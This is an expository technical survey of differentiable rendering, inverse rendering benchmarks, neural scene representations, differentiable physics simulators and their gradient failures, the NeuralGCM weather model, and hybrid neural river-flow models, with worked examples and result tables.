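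*3DSS* (2026) describes differentiable path tracers as rigorous but orders of magnitude slower than rasterization. They are now practical for single objects, however. In *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) fit shape, materials and light together in 1,000 steps, taking about six minutes on one graphics processor.

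An exact gradient can still be useless. Suppose a photograph shows a white disc on black, and the renderer draws a disc to its left that doesn't overlap it. Moving the drawn disc slightly to the right leaves the squared error unchanged, so the gradient for its position is zero. The gradient for its size makes it shrink, because it covers only pixels that should be black. Blurring the drawn disc spreads some of its light onto the white one's position, so the gradient then moves it to the right. This is a reason to use soft rasterization at the start of a fit, despite its bias. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026) avoids renderer gradients and uses a generative network to propose scenes, partly because of such local minima.

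### Albedo and light

Even a perfect fit may not recover the true scene. A matte surface with albedo 0.5 under light of strength 0.8 has brightness 0.4, and so does one with albedo 0.8 under light of strength 0.5. The photograph determines only the product of albedo and light strength, just as travel times determined only the ratio of length to speed. If albedo and light strength both start at 1, gradient descent on the squared error lowers them together until each is about 0.63, which matches neither scene. Photographs from other angles don't help, because a matte surface looks equally bright from every angle. Under a new light of strength 1, the three solutions give brightnesses of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.63.

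One factor for the whole scene would be a minor problem, but albedo and light can be traded against each other separately at every point. If a shadow blocks half the light in one spot, the brightness there falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Dark paint with albedo 0.25 in full light could produce the same brightness. *IntrinsicAnything* (2024) lists this as one of two basic ambiguities, along with the confusion of albedo and the gentle shading on a curved surface. A fit that represents the shadow as dark paint reproduces every photograph, but the dark patch remains when the light moves.

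A second photograph under different lighting shows whether a dark spot is shadow or dark paint, even if nobody has measured the light. If the spot is now as bright as its surroundings, the shadow has moved and the paint is the same. Finding the albedo itself requires a known light. At strength 1, a brightness of 0.5 means an albedo of 0.5. *OpenIllumination* (2023) provides photographs of real objects under many controlled lights for such tests.

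### Tests with new lighting

Relighting tests check whether a method has separated an object's material from the light falling on it. For *Stanford-ORB* (2023), Kuang, Zhang and colleagues photographed 14 objects, each in three everyday settings, scanned their shapes and measured the surrounding light with a chrome ball. For *Objects With Lighting* (2024), Ummenhofer, Agrawal and colleagues captured eight objects in three environments each. In both benchmarks, a method reconstructs an object from photographs taken in one place, then renders it with the light measured in another. Both rescale the brightness before scoring because the methods cannot recover its overall scale. Scores are in decibels (dB), and a gain of 3 dB roughly halves the squared error.

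The table shows three methods on *Objects With Lighting*. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Method | New views, original light | New light |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsuba+NeuS | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| TensoIR | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| NVDiffrec | 25.3 | 22.6 |

NVDiffrec renders new views about as well as Mitsuba+NeuS but is 3.6 dB worse under new light. Ummenhofer and colleagues point out that methods that do not calculate blocked light cannot reproduce shadows, such as the one inside a porcelain mug. During the fit, such a renderer can match a shadow in the photographs only by darkening the material. The new-view score does not reveal this compensation. Across nine methods, two of three image measures correlated between the new-view and new-light tasks, but the decibel score did not.

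Ummenhofer and colleagues assembled a simple baseline, Mitsuba+NeuS, from existing tools. It fits the shape first, then holds it fixed while fitting the materials and light by path tracing. It outperformed methods that fit everything together, which is evidence against joint optimization, though the methods also use different renderers. Hwangbo and colleagues, however, found that refining the shape along with the materials and light helped. On one synthetic benchmark, their full system beat an older competitor by 1.4 dB, but with the shape fixed it could fall behind.

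Good results on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. NVDiffrecMC, a path-traced successor to NVDiffrec, came second of ten on a synthetic relighting benchmark using shapes from NeuS. The same combination came eleventh of thirteen on *Objects With Lighting*, which uses real images. Ummenhofer and colleagues suspect that the synthetic benchmark favored the method because its images came from a similar kind of renderer. But on *Stanford-ORB*, which also uses real images, NVDiffrecMC was the best of the methods that had to recover shape and material themselves. Each collection has so few objects that a lead on one benchmark is weak evidence.

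### Priors for materials

Photographs under a second light are often unavailable, so most systems add assumptions. Older systems penalize abrupt changes in material or assume white light. Newer ones use a network that has learned from many synthetic scenes what materials usually look like. The network can make mistakes, and its predictions for different photographs of the same object may disagree.

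Hwangbo and colleagues use the network's predictions only to decide which surface points have similar materials. Those points share variables, and the renderer determines the values from the photographs. To isolate the effect of this choice, they compared it with two alternatives in the same pipeline. The table gives average scores in dB on four synthetic scenes.

| Material variables | New views | New light | Albedo |
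|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each point, no prior | 34.1 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Separate, with the prior as an extra loss | 34.0 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Shared between similar points | 34.2 | 32.3 | 33.1 |

The new views are almost equally good in all three cases, but sharing variables halves the squared error in albedo. Separate variables can represent the true albedo about 1.3 dB more accurately than shared ones, but the optimizer ends up 6.5 dB short of the best they can represent. This is partly because the updates are noisy. When each point has its own variables, only 8% of an albedo update is consistent across different choices of training photographs. Pooling the gradients of similar points raises this to 61%.

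The method's accuracy depends on the prior. When Hwangbo and colleagues grouped points by their true albedo, the albedo score rose to 34.8 dB. If the network fails to distinguish two materials, the fit cannot separate them because they share variables, and fine printed detail may disappear. On seven real scenes from *Stanford-ORB*, the prior improved relighting from 26.9 to 27.9 dB, and the gain was the same whether the prior was applied as a loss or through shared variables.

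The metallic parameter was hard to recover because a surface can look similar with different combinations of base colour and metallic character. When the optimizer adjusts both, the metallic value tends to settle between 0 and 1, although real materials are nearly always one or the other. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore fix it at zero in their main experiments. Letting it vary changes the relighting score by less than 0.3 dB on the synthetic benchmarks, so even relighting is a weak test of whether the metallic value matches the real material.

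### Radiance fields and false shapes

In 2020 Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced neural radiance fields (NeRF), which drop materials and lights altogether. A network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a density, which depends only on the point, and a colour, which may also depend on the direction. The renderer samples points along the line of sight of each pixel and blends their colours:

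pixel = sum over points i of cᵢ × oᵢ × (product of 1 − oⱼ over all nearer points j)

Here c is colour and o is opacity, which is computed from the density. If a point with colour 0.9 and opacity o lies in front of an opaque background with colour 0.2, the pixel's value is 0.2 + 0.7o. This is the formula from the edge example, but here the program computes it explicitly, so automatic differentiation finds its derivative with respect to o, which is 0.7. Training can therefore turn a semi-transparent volume into solid surfaces without edge sampling.

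NeRF's colour output represents all the light that leaves a point in a given direction, including the effects of shadows and reflections. NeRF doesn't represent the light source separately, so the lighting can't be replaced, and Kuang and colleagues could not include NeRF in their relighting test.

Letting colour change with viewing direction also makes the shape ambiguous. Suppose three cameras photograph a flat wall. Their lines of sight cross at a point in the empty space in front of it, then reach red, green and blue paint. An opaque point at the crossing reproduces all three pixels if it looks red from the first camera, green from the second and blue from the third. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this ambiguity in *NeRF++* by forcing the density to form a sphere and training only the colours on 50 images of a toy bulldozer. The result reproduced the training images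 very well, but views from new positions were wrong.

Ordinary NeRF mostly avoids such solutions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of its network. The viewing direction enters near the end and in a coarse encoding, so the colour at a point can change only gradually with direction, whereas a false shape needs rapid changes. When they treated position and direction equally, scores on new views fell by between 2 and 7 dB on three real scenes. The layout therefore acts as a prior for smooth reflections. This makes shiny objects harder to represent, because their colour does change quickly with direction. *VDN-NeRF* (2023) describes this as a trade-off between representing such effects and recovering correct geometry.

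A method can render new views well and still recover a poor shape. On *Stanford-ORB*, NeRF scored slightly higher on new views than InvRender, which models surfaces and materials (26.3 against 25.9 dB), but NeRF's average shape error was 62.05, against 0.44 for InvRender. Part of this difference comes from scenes on which NeRF failed. IDR, which represents an explicit surface but no separate materials, did better than either method on both measures, with 30.1 dB and a shape error of 0.30.

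More viewpoints help here, unlike with matte albedo. A false point needs another colour for each additional camera, while the true point on a matte wall needs only one colour for all of them. With few photographs, extra assumptions have to rule out the false points. Fang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method*, list penalties that favour smooth, sparse or compact densities. Their own method uses a formula to calculate the colours from the density and the photographs.

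### Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the network with many soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each has a position, size, orientation, opacity and direction-dependent colour. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them with much the same formula as NeRF. It can do this in real time because it doesn't have to evaluate a network at many points for every pixel.

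The blobs are also easy to edit. A user can select those that make up a chair and move them across the room, but the chair's shadow stays behind because it is part of the colour of the floor's blobs. Only some of the blobs' parameters describe anything physical.

Some researchers have added physics back to the renderer. IRGS assigns materials to flat blobs and traces light between them. 3DSS does inverse rendering with small surface discs and computes edge gradients from how much of a pixel each surface layer covers. The recovered scenes can be relit, but these methods bring back the ambiguity between material and light.

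Explicit 3D structure may not be necessary if the only goal is to produce new views. In a test with four photographs of each object, GS-LRM, a network that outputs Gaussian blobs, scored 29.6 dB. LVSM, which outputs the new image without any 3D representation, scored 31.7 dB. Both received the camera positions as input.

### Geometry in a single pass

Apart from the last two, the methods so far fit each scene separately, as does classical reconstruction. Classical reconstruction finds matching points in the photographs and then runs bundle adjustment, which moves the cameras and the 3D points until the points project to the right pixels. VGGSfM made this pipeline differentiable and trained it end to end. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced nearly all of it with a transformer of 1.2 billion parameters that outputs cameras, depth maps and 3D points for up to hundreds of photographs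 at once. The transformer's layers alternate between processing each photograph separately and processing all of them together, and it has almost no other structure designed for the task.

The table compares camera estimates from ten photographs per scene on RealEstate10K, a collection that none of the systems trained on. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the errors in the cameras' relative rotation and movement are smaller.

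| System | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Classical pipeline (COLMAP) with learned matching | 45.2 | about 15 s |
| VGGSfM, with differentiable bundle adjustment | 78.9 | about 10 s |
| VGGT | 85.3 | about 0.2 s |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | about 1.8 s |

The network with the least built-in geometry beat the differentiable pipeline, but applying classical optimization afterwards still removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. Wang and colleagues also tried bundle adjustment during training. It looked promising in small experiments, but they dropped it because it made each training step about four times slower.

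Applying an engineered formula to the network's own output also helped. VGGT can predict 3D points directly, or a program can calculate them from the predicted depth and camera using elementary geometry. On the ETH3D benchmark, the calculated points had an average error of 0.677, compared with 0.709 for the directly predicted ones. The design doesn't force the two sets to agree. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues removed the direct prediction and calculated the points by formula, mainly to save memory. This guarantees that the points match the depth and camera within each photograph, although two photographs can still imply different positions for the same wall.

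The larger gains came from scale. The new model has up to 10 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 times as much labelled data. At a fixed model size, increasing the training set from about 2,000 to 2 million sequences reduced the error in 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073. The next table gives camera scores on photographs of static scenes (ETH3D) and on an animated film with moving characters (Sintel). The Sintel score counts only errors below 3 degrees, while the ETH3D score allows up to 30.

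| System | ETH3D | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM, optimization for moving scenes | 38.1 | 22.5 |
| VGGT | 62.1 | 15.0 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 87.0 | 16.2 |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion parameters | 90.4 | 40.0 |

Until this model, optimization was still ahead on precise camera estimates for Sintel.

The outputs of these networks represent depths and cameras to the extent that training compared them with measured or calculated values. The odometer readings in the travel-time example were the same remedy. It works on average but doesn't guarantee an accurate reconstruction of a particular scene. From a drone video with a rolling camera, Depth Anything 3 produced several copies of a single tower. *FastVGGT* (2025) reports that VGGT's predictions tend to drift on long image sequences. The networks also don't recover material or light, so their output can't replace a physically based reconstruction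 for relighting an object.

Much of the missing geometry is now used to prepare the training data. Wang and colleagues labeled ordinary videos by matching points between frames, running bundle adjustment in COLMAP and checking whether the resulting depths agreed across views. They started with about 40 million videos and kept 0.8 million.

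## Physics simulators and the failures of their gradients

A physics simulator computes how a scene changes over time, whereas a renderer draws it at one moment. Engineers use simulators to train robots and test designs, and weather services use them to make forecasts. A simulator's gradients are unreliable where two bodies touch, much as a renderer's are at the edge of a surface. A simulator also repeats its calculation hundreds or thousands of times, which can magnify a small sensitivity until the gradient is useless.

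### One step, many times

A simulator advances a state s, such as the positions and velocities of all the bodies, by a short time:

next s = Φ(s, θ)

Here Φ is the step function and θ stands for the parameters, which could be a friction coefficient or the weights of a neural network that controls a robot. A change in θ affects the result of every step, and each of these effects passes through all the later steps. For a run of T steps, numbered from 0, the chain rule gives

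derivative of the final state = sum over steps t of A(T−1) × … × A(t+1) × B(t)

where B(t) is the direct effect of θ on the result of step t, and each A is the effect of one state on the next. If the state has several components, the A's and B's are matrices of derivatives, known as Jacobians.

The product of A's causes most of the gradient failures. In the one-number simulator "next s = a × s + θ", every A equals a and every B equals 1. The derivative of s with respect to θ after 100 steps is 10 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 1 and about 138,000 for a = 1.1.

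Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for the backward run by storing only some of the states. In a run of 10,000 steps, a program can store every hundredth state and recompute one stretch of 100 steps at a time during the backward run. It then holds about 200 states instead of 10,000, and the recomputation adds roughly one extra forward run.

### Early successes in control

The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces differentiable simulation back to computer animation. By 2003, researchers were differentiating smoke simulators so that animators could steer the smoke into a chosen shape.

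Machine learning brought the idea to a wider audience. In Flux's *Differentiable Control Problems*, Mike Innes, Neethu Maria Joy and Tejan Karmali trained a network to aim a simulated trebuchet. The network takes a target distance and wind speed and chooses the counterweight and release angle. The simulator computes where the projectile lands, and training backpropagates the error through the simulation to the network's weights. After five minutes of training on one laptop core, a sample throw missed by 16 cm, or about 0.3%.

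Innes and his co-authors had similar success with two standard tests of reinforcement learning, which normally works by trial and error without derivatives. One controller learned to balance a pole on a cart in about five attempts, while reinforcement learning needs hundreds. Another learned to swing up a pendulum in a single attempt. Both systems are small and smooth, and nothing collides. They also pointed out that they had trained and tested in the same simulator, so the controllers never faced conditions that the simulator models incorrectly.

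### Chaos

In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart exponentially. If a small disturbance grows as exp(t), the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state is about 5 × 10⁸ after 20 time units. This derivative is correct, but it predicts the outcome only for changes to the initial state of around a billionth or less, and gradient descent needs much larger steps.

Training usually averages over random noise, for example in a robot's actions, and the average result can change smoothly even when single runs are chaotic. There are two main ways to estimate the gradient of this average. The pathwise estimate differentiates each noisy run and averages the derivatives. The sampled estimate, also known as REINFORCE or the zeroth-order estimate, multiplies each run's result by the noise that produced it. Unlike the pathwise estimate, it also works for programs whose code can't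 be inspected.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference with a shallow bowl covered in ripples. One version of their function is

loss = (x/10)² + 0.1 × sin(100x)

with Gaussian noise of width 0.3 added to x. At x = 5 the noise averages out the ripples and leaves a slope of 0.1. But the slope in a single run lies anywhere between about −10 and 10, so the pathwise estimate needs around 500,000 runs to reach an accuracy of 0.01. The ripples change the loss itself by only 0.1, and the sampled estimate needs about 1,000 runs for the same accuracy, if one subtracts the noise-free loss from each result.

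Metz and colleagues found this pattern in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a neural network. The loss was a smooth function of the network's weights for short runs but became jagged for longer ones. Averaging over the randomness in the robot's actions made it smooth again, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. With ordinary initial weights, many eigenvalues of the step's Jacobian were larger than 1, as in the example with a = 1.1. When they shrank the weights by a factor of 100, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient hardly grew. So whether a simulator's gradients are usable depends partly on what the robot is doing.

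The same failure occurred when they trained an optimizer by differentiating through its steps, and when they tuned the size of disks packed into a box. Earlier work on the packing problem had obtained useful gradients by starting close to a stable packing. When the disks started at random positions, a tiny change led to a different packing, and the gradients exploded.

Even rounding errors can make a gradient unreliable. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs in double precision and again in single precision, which keeps about half as many digits. After 80 steps the two losses differed by about two parts in 10,000, but the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, had fallen to 0.79. After 320 steps it was below 0.5, and the size of the gradient showed no sign of the problem.

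### Jumps and stiff contact

A single collision can make the pathwise estimate wrong, even without chaos. For example, if standard Gaussian noise is added to the input of a function that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, the average output rises smoothly, with a slope of 0.40 at the threshold. But the derivative in every run is zero, so the pathwise estimate is zero however many runs it uses. The sampled estimate, which sums the noise values of the runs that end above the threshold and divides by the total number of runs, is 0.40 on average.

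Many simulators avoid jumps by treating a hard surface as a stiff spring. The gradients then have the correct average but can have an enormous variance. For example, a 1 kg ball flies at 1 m/s towards a wall and bounces back at the same speed. Its starting distance from the wall has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m. Without this noise, the ball would reach the wall exactly when its velocity is measured. The true derivative of the average velocity with respect to the starting distance is 0.80.

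| Wall | Balls measured in mid-bounce | Largest derivative in one run | Average of pathwise estimate | Variance, pathwise | Variance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, 10,000 N/m | 1.3% | 100 | 0.80 | 62 | 0.36 |
| Spring, 1,000,000 N/m | 0.13% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 630 | 0.36 |
| Rigid | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

When the wall is modeled as a spring, the whole pathwise gradient comes from the few balls in mid-bounce. With the stiffer spring, a batch of 100 runs has an 88% chance of containing no such ball. Both the estimate and its measured variance are then zero, so the estimate looks perfectly reliable. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues call this empirical bias in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). The estimate is right on average over infinitely many runs, but in practice it behaves like the wrong estimate for a rigid wall.

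Suh and colleagues compared the two estimates on small simulated tasks.

| Task | Pathwise estimate | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball as far as possible past a wall | Stalled in a flat region | Found the best throw |
| Hit a pivoting bar to transfer as much momentum as possible | Aimed past the end of the bar and missed | Kept a safe margin |
| Push one block with another, soft contact | Better | Worse |
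| The same, contact 100 times stiffer | Worse | Better |
| Move a body by friction with another | Fast at first, then failed after the body slid off | Succeeded |
| Return balls to a target with a paddle | Missed many balls | Succeeded |

The results suggest why reinforcement learning without simulator gradients has done so well on robots. But the bound that Suh and colleagues prove for the variance of the sampled estimate grows with the number of time steps multiplied by the number of control inputs, so using this estimate can be slow on smooth problems with many inputs.

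The noise also changes the problem being solved. In the task with the bar, the best aim without noise is right at the edge, where the slightest error makes the ball miss. Averaging over noisy shots favours a safer aim, which may be what an engineer wants. The width of the noise has the same role here as the temperature of a relaxation.

### Mixed estimates

A natural compromise is to combine the two:

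mixed estimate = α × pathwise + (1 − α) × sampled

If the two estimates are independent, the mixture's variance is lowest when α is the variance of the sampled estimate divided by the sum of both variances. For the wall with the softer spring, α is 0.006, so the mixture correctly gives almost no weight to the pathwise estimate. But this rule fails when no ball in the batch is in mid-bounce. The measured pathwise variance is then zero, so α becomes 1 and the mixture equals the pathwise estimate, which is zero.

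Suh and colleagues therefore reduce α when the two estimates differ by more than a set tolerance. In their tasks, this version followed whichever estimate worked better and was sometimes slightly faster than both.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed that the simple variance rule is unreliable when there are jumps. They also found that the tolerance had to be tuned for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With few samples, the method often fell back on the sampled estimate even when the pathwise one was good. Their replacement test compares the variation in the results to the variation in the gradients. At the rigid wall, for instance, velocities vary between −1 and 1 while all the gradients are zero, which is only possible if there is a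 jump. The same setting of this test worked on all the tasks.

On larger simulated robots, however, detecting jumps made little difference. Onoda and colleagues made the contacts 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best method on both was the simple variance rule, applied separately to each time step and each action. Even in the "stiff" version of the pushing task, the problem was variance, not bias. For these robots, the main problem seems to be noisy gradients, although a task that depends on barely hitting or missing something may still need a test for jumps.

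### Shorter runs

Another remedy is to cut the chain of derivatives. In the example with a = 1.1, counting only the effects of the last ten steps reduces the derivative from 138,000 to 16. The shortened gradient is much less noisy, but it ignores any consequence that takes longer to appear.

Metz and colleagues tried this on Ant with runs of 400 steps. Training with the full gradient failed despite an extensive search for good settings, and limiting the gradient's size also failed. Cutting the chain into pieces worked only within a narrow range of lengths. If the pieces were too short, the robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and if they were too long, it learned nothing. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no simulator gradients, easily outperformed all their gradient-based attempts.

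Later methods add a second network that estimates how much reward will follow after the cut. Shu and colleagues describe a project by Clemens Schwarke and co-workers that trained a four-legged robot's gait this way in a simulator with smoothed contacts. The gait worked on the real robot without further training. This is much better evidence than a good score in the simulator, though one successful gait doesn't show that the gradients were accurate.

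### The moment of impact

Simulators advance in discrete time steps, which can reverse the sign of a gradient. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a point that moves towards the floor at 1 m/s, without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed. If the point starts 1 cm higher, it reaches the floor later, has less time to rise and ends 1 cm lower, so the true derivative of its final height with respect to its starting height is −1.

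A simple simulator with steps of 0.1 s moves the point 10 cm per step and reverses its velocity once it reaches the floor. Starting slightly higher usually leaves the number of steps down and up unchanged, so the point ends slightly higher, and automatic differentiation returns +1. Each time the starting height has risen by another 10 cm, the bounce comes one step later and the final height abruptly drops by 20 cm. These drops make the overall trend correct but contribute nothing to the derivative. Smaller steps make the drops smaller and more frequent, but the derivative between them is still +1.

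For a perfectly elastic bounce, the remedy is to compute the exact time of impact and split the time step there. Suh and colleagues had already done this in the paddle task, but the pathwise gradient estimate still failed because a ball can hit or miss the paddle.

With a spring-like contact, smaller time steps do correct the gradient, because the force changes smoothly, but they make the simulation much slower. Paulus and colleagues added variable time steps to MJX, a version of the widely used robot simulator MuJoCo. The simulator computes each step with two methods of different accuracy, and if their results differ too much, it repeats the calculation with a shorter step. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the error in the gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

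Even an accurate gradient doesn't help if the objects never touch. When a billiard shot misses the black ball, the black ball's final position doesn't depend on the shot, so the gradient is zero. The same problem arises when a rendered disc doesn't overlap the one in the photograph. Paulus and colleagues let contact forces act across a small gap, but only in the backward run, so the simulated balls still have to touch to affect each other. The gradient then gives a direction for moving the white ball closer to the black one.

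### What softened contact gives up

If the forces across a gap also acted in the forward run, a four-legged robot would hover above the ground as if on a foam mat. Ordinary spring contacts have less obvious defects. A 10 kg robot standing on a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m sinks in by about 1 cm, and a bounce takes 0.1 s. Raising the stiffness to 1,000,000 N/m reduces these to 0.1 mm and 0.01 s, but it makes the gradients much noisier and requires shorter time steps.

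Softened friction causes a similar problem. Real friction can hold a box still on a slope, but many simulators make friction proportional to sliding speed up to a threshold, such as 1 cm/s, to avoid a jump between sticking and slipping. If it takes half the maximum friction to balance gravity, the box slides at 0.5 cm/s and moves 30 cm in a minute. Lowering the threshold reduces this creep but makes the change in friction more abrupt and brings back the empirical bias.

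A controller trained on soft contacts can learn to rely on such errors and then fail on a real robot. Several simulators therefore use one contact model for the simulation and a softer one for the gradient. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) computes nearly hard contact with a solver that approaches the solution through a series of softer problems, and it obtains the gradient by implicit differentiation of one of them. Its time-stepping method also conserves energy and momentum, whichever gradient the user chooses.

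Shu and colleagues point out that such a gradient may not be the gradient of the motion the simulator computed, and that the usual proofs that gradient descent converges don't apply to it. It can still be the more useful one, but only a test on the task can show whether it is.

Simulators that run on graphics processors now typically provide gradients, though often for only part of the software. Newton generates them automatically for some of its solvers but not for its MuJoCo solver, and Genesis provides them for materials it represents as particles on a grid. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) uses Newton to train a robot arm controller on a reaching task.

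### Solvers that stop early

In many simulators of cloth and other deformable bodies, the next state at each step is the solution of an equation, which an iterative solver approximates in a few rounds. A program can differentiate through the rounds that ran (unrolling) or apply implicit differentiation to the equation. The two gradients agree once the solver and its sensitivities have converged, but real-time simulators usually stop after one to ten rounds.

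For a chain of 24 masses with very stiff springs, Shu and colleagues found that the two gradients were nearly perpendicular at this stage. To find out how much this matters, they used each gradient in 40 random problems to fit the spring stiffnesses of a shorter, softer chain to a target position. The table gives the median loss after training as a percentage of the initial loss.

| Solver rounds | Target from the same solver: rounds differentiated | Same target: equation differentiated | Target from a converged solver: rounds differentiated | Same target: equation differentiated |
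|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11 | 15 | 97 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 89 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 46 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

When the same unconverged solver produced the target, the true stiffnesses reproduce it exactly, and the choice of gradient hardly matters from two rounds onwards. But the true stiffnesses can't reproduce a target from a converged solver, because the fitted simulator stops too early. In that case, differentiating through the rounds gives a far better fit at two and four rounds, though the stiffnesses have probably moved away from their true values to compensate for the solver's error.

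### NeuralGCM

The problems of chaos and long runs also arise in global weather models. A general circulation model solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid that covers the Earth. It approximates clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell with simplified formulas, which scientists tune by hand. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which keeps the fluid solver in differentiable form and replaces the formulas with a neural network.

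The network processes each vertical column of the atmosphere separately, with the same weights everywhere. Its inputs include the temperature, wind and moisture in the column, the incoming sunlight and the sea surface temperature. It outputs rates of change, which the program adds to those from the fluid solver before advancing to the next step.

Earlier hybrid models used a network trained on its own and then inserted into the solver, and they often drifted or became unstable. Kochkov and colleagues instead trained the network through the solver, comparing whole forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They started with 6-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them, up to 3 days for the models that make a single forecast and 5 days for those that make many random ones. Starting short was critical because the untrained model was useless beyond the first few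 hours or days. By the end of training, gradients passed through hundreds of steps.

Small weather patterns become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so the main error term for the single-forecast models excludes more fine detail as the forecast gets longer. Otherwise, a model that predicted a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place would have a larger error than one that predicted no storm, and training would produce blurred forecasts.

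In tests on 2020 weather, GraphCast, a fully learned model, and the most detailed version of NeuralGCM had the lowest errors over the first one to three days. For longer forecasts, meteorologists prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. NeuralGCM's ensemble had lower errors than the European weather centre's (ECMWF) for almost all variables and up to 15 days ahead. NeuralGCM's single forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's but blurrier than those of ECMWF's physical model. They also preserved the balance between the forces due to pressure differences and the Earth's rotation better than GraphCast did, and almost as well as the physical model.

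NeuralGCM can also run for years if it receives the observed sea temperatures. Of 37 two-year runs, 35 finished without becoming unstable, as did 22 of 37 forty-year runs with a coarser grid. The stable runs followed the observed warming trend. In a one-year run, the model produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5 and 40 in a far more detailed physical model. It simulates 70,000 days in 24 hours on one processor, while the detailed model simulates 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Training on forecasts of a few days was therefore enough to produce realistic climate statistics, but it did not guarantee stability, and a user has to run a simulation to find out whether it will fail.

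Conservation is also incomplete. The fluid solver moves air and water between columns according to the equations, but the network can change a column's contents directly. Kochkov and colleagues list adherence to physical constraints among the remaining problems. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, held global average surface pressure fixed to keep their NeuralGCM runs stable. This average measures the total weight of the air, so a model that conserved air by construction would hardly need the correction.

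The original network also outputs only the net change of water in a column. A column that gains 2 mm by evaporation and loses 3 mm as rain has the same output as one that only loses 1 mm as rain. A later version learned rainfall from satellite measurements, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) credits the differentiable solver with making this direct training possible.

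Some fully learned models can now also simulate the climate of recent decades stably and accurately, an ability that had set NeuralGCM apart. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) name three such models, ACE2, DLESyM and cBottle. Long, stable runs therefore no longer require a fluid solver. Henn and colleagues compared eight AI models, two of them versions of NeuralGCM, over the years 1979 to 2024. The AI models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend.

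Built-in physics might matter more in a climate unlike the training data. In the AIMIP comparison, the models' predictions diverged when the organizers raised all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 degrees. The first NeuralGCM had responded plausibly to 1 or 2 degrees of warming, but at 4 degrees its response differed from what physical models predict. Chen and colleagues tested the later version and found that global temperature and rainfall responded much as in conventional models, even at 4 degrees, but the warming of the upper atmosphere and the winds in the stratosphere still differed. Conventional models are the only standard of comparison because no observations of such a climate exist.

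## River-flow models with a trained network inside

Hydrologists also put neural networks inside physical models, but their models are far smaller than NeuralGCM and much easier to take apart. One research group replaced the physical part with a deliberately wrong one, retrained the whole system and measured how much its accuracy fell.

### Stores, fluxes and parameters

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. A bucket model describes it as a few stores of water, such as snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and measures each in millimetres of depth over the whole area. Flows of water, or fluxes, connect the stores, and the account always balances:

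change in storage = precipitation − evapotranspiration − river flow

Evapotranspiration is the water that soil and plants return to the air.

The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a variant of a widely used Swedish model named HBV, has five stores and eight parameters. Snow stays in its own store until it melts. If rain and meltwater together exceed a threshold, the excess goes to a fast-flow store. The rest enters the soil, and part of it passes through to deeper stores:

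water leaving the soil = water entering × (soil moisture ÷ capacity)^β

If the soil is half full and 10 mm enters, 5 mm passes through at β = 1 and 2.5 mm at β = 2. The water that passes through feeds an interflow store and a slower baseflow store. Each day, these two stores and the fast-flow store each release their contents divided by a recession parameter k, so a store with 50 mm and k = 10 days releases 5 mm. The river flow is the sum of the three outflows.

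Nobody can measure β or k for a whole catchment, so hydrologists calibrate them by searching for the constant values that best reproduce past river flow.

### A network that sets the parameters

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes weather data day by day and stores information from earlier days. When trained on hundreds of catchments at once, it usually predicts river flow more accurately than a bucket model, but it predicts only flow.

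In the hybrid, the LSTM instead outputs new parameters each day for a bucket model, which calculates the flow. The loss compares this flow with river gauge measurements, and gradients pass back through the buckets to the network's weights. These gradients rarely explode as they do in other simulators, because a store that releases a tenth of its water each day also shrinks any disturbance by a tenth. The water balance holds by construction, whatever parameters the network outputs.

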